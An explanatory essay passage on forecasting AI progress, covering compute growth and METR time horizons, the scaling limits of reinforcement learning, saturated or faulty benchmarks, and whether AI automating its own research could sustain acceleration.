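Small changes in the growth rate delay distant milestones by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and it would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the old trend implies. The effect of compute also seemed to weaken slightly in the largest models they tested. If that continues, AI would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years behind the old trend instead of two.

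These forecasts rest on 30 data points from two model families and assume that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR has since measured faster growth in horizons from 2024. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. In its first report on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect, because companies would partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms.

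### Did reasoning training replace pre-training?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs were producing smaller gains at OpenAI and its rivals. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, so a successor was already on sale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no stall. Its best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, about 90% faster than before, and by about 14 points a year up to September 2026. If April is the right date, reasoning training can't explain the whole acceleration, since the first reasoning model came out five months later. Still, the succession looks successful, because the aggregate trend continued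 whether or not the pre-training trend had stalled.

Reasoning training may have limits of its own. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares improving a reasoning model through more reinforcement learning with letting it think longer when it is used (inference). In OpenAI's chart of mathematics competition scores for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

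Companies could afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute at first because they started from very little. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as xAI reported for Grok 4, it can't grow much faster than total training compute. At fivefold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years. Ord expects most further gains from reasoning to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model. A forum version of his argument, *How well does RL scale*, adds that growth in pre-training compute has also stalled.

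Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart has only a few points and no numbers on its compute axis. Better methods can also make scores rise faster with compute. In one study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If reinforcement learning scores rose twice as steeply, a hundredfold increase in compute would be enough, which would take about three years at fivefold annual growth.

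The cost of longer thinking also falls quickly. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but cautions that small models do unusually well on benchmarks. This decline eases Ord's worry about lasting costs more than his worry about progress, since the newest capabilities would still be expensive when they first appear.

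In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-curves to experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. S-curves level off, so with a fixed method, extra compute should eventually stop helping. Steady progress from reinforcement learning would then depend on new methods and tasks.

### When the test runs out

A flat line on a chart of AI progress may only mean that the test has no harder questions left.

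- METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.
- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved.
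- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

About 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%. A model trained on the expected answers could score higher without being better at programming, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. An analyst who treated a plateau on this test as a stall would mistake the test's flaws for the model's limits. The analyst could avoid this mistake by checking why the remaining answers fail and whether scores still rise on harder tests.

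The units of a test can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it takes a person. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

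*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for the best model of 2023, 40 minutes for 2024 and about 6 hours for 2025. The two increases are almost the same size on a logarithmic chart, but most of the first falls within the flat range, so the gain was probably larger in 2025 than in 2024.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's chart. But they warn that tasks longer than a day may not follow the same pattern. If difficulty rises steeply with length beyond a day, time horizons could grow more slowly even while ability grows at its old rate. If difficulty stays flat, horizons could jump with little real progress.

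### A technology that does part of its own research

Chips helped engineers design better chips, but none of the earlier technologies took over as much of the research as AI may. If AI did enough of the research, capabilities could keep improving even after compute and the number of researchers stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop would have to be. In simplified form,

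loop strength = r · ε · 6.5

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, estimated at about 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Progress sustains itself at a strength of 1, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

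Their rough estimate is that each extra point raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Going from no speedup to a fourfold one over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

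The next table shows what this would mean if compute and the number of researchers stopped growing today. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling each year, and that without help from AI, a fixed research effort would raise efficiency by the same amount, not the same percentage, every year.

| Loop strength | Algorithmic efficiency after five years | Gain in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
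| 0 | 6.5 times today's | 20% |
| 0.56 | 16 times | 42% |
| 1 | 243 times | 200% |
| 1.2 | Infinite on paper after 4.6 years | |

At the estimated strength, progress would continue for years but keep slowing. If the strength were above 1, progress would accelerate until something outside the formula stopped it.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give the loop a strength of 0.14 to 0.28. It would then have to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam gives a similar figure of 5 to 10 times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

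But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Neither figure measures how much faster research went, since a programmer may produce far more code without making many more discoveries.

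The pace of progress is better evidence, but accounts of it conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. By early November, according to Leighton Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the company had acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse had made a video on the subject for an advocacy group, so his account needs confirmation from Anthropic.

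METR, an outside evaluator, also examined why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, in a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is the strongest evidence so far that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, which the model by Whitfill and colleagues doesn't allow. But METR relied on Anthropic's private data and internal capability index. Compute was also still growing, so the report doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

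Other observers are more cautious. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers it too early to tell whether progress is accelerating, partly because an unusually large increase in compute may explain the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. Noahpinion summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Chips also became more expensive to improve, but their progress continued while research budgets kept growing.

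### The slow part of research

Even very capable AI can speed up only the work it does. By Amdahl's law, if 30% of a research project still takes as long as before, the whole project can go at most 3.3 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up of all research would require the part that isn't sped up to be less than a quarter of the work.

Human judgement could be the slow part, since people still choose most research questions and check the results, but this may change. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good research question.

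Agents also run out of easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a small language model faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run.

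Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up, because many of them require training a model and waiting. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of its models, and the rest went to experiments and other training. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers it very unlikely that AI will make research 100 times faster within a few years if the time experiments take is included. If compute stopped growing, a larger team of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

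Faster researchers could partly make up for this by planning better experiments or running smaller ones, but how much they could make up is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate in 2025 how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments, and their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by giving their teams random amounts of labour and compute, but they acknowledge this would be expensive.
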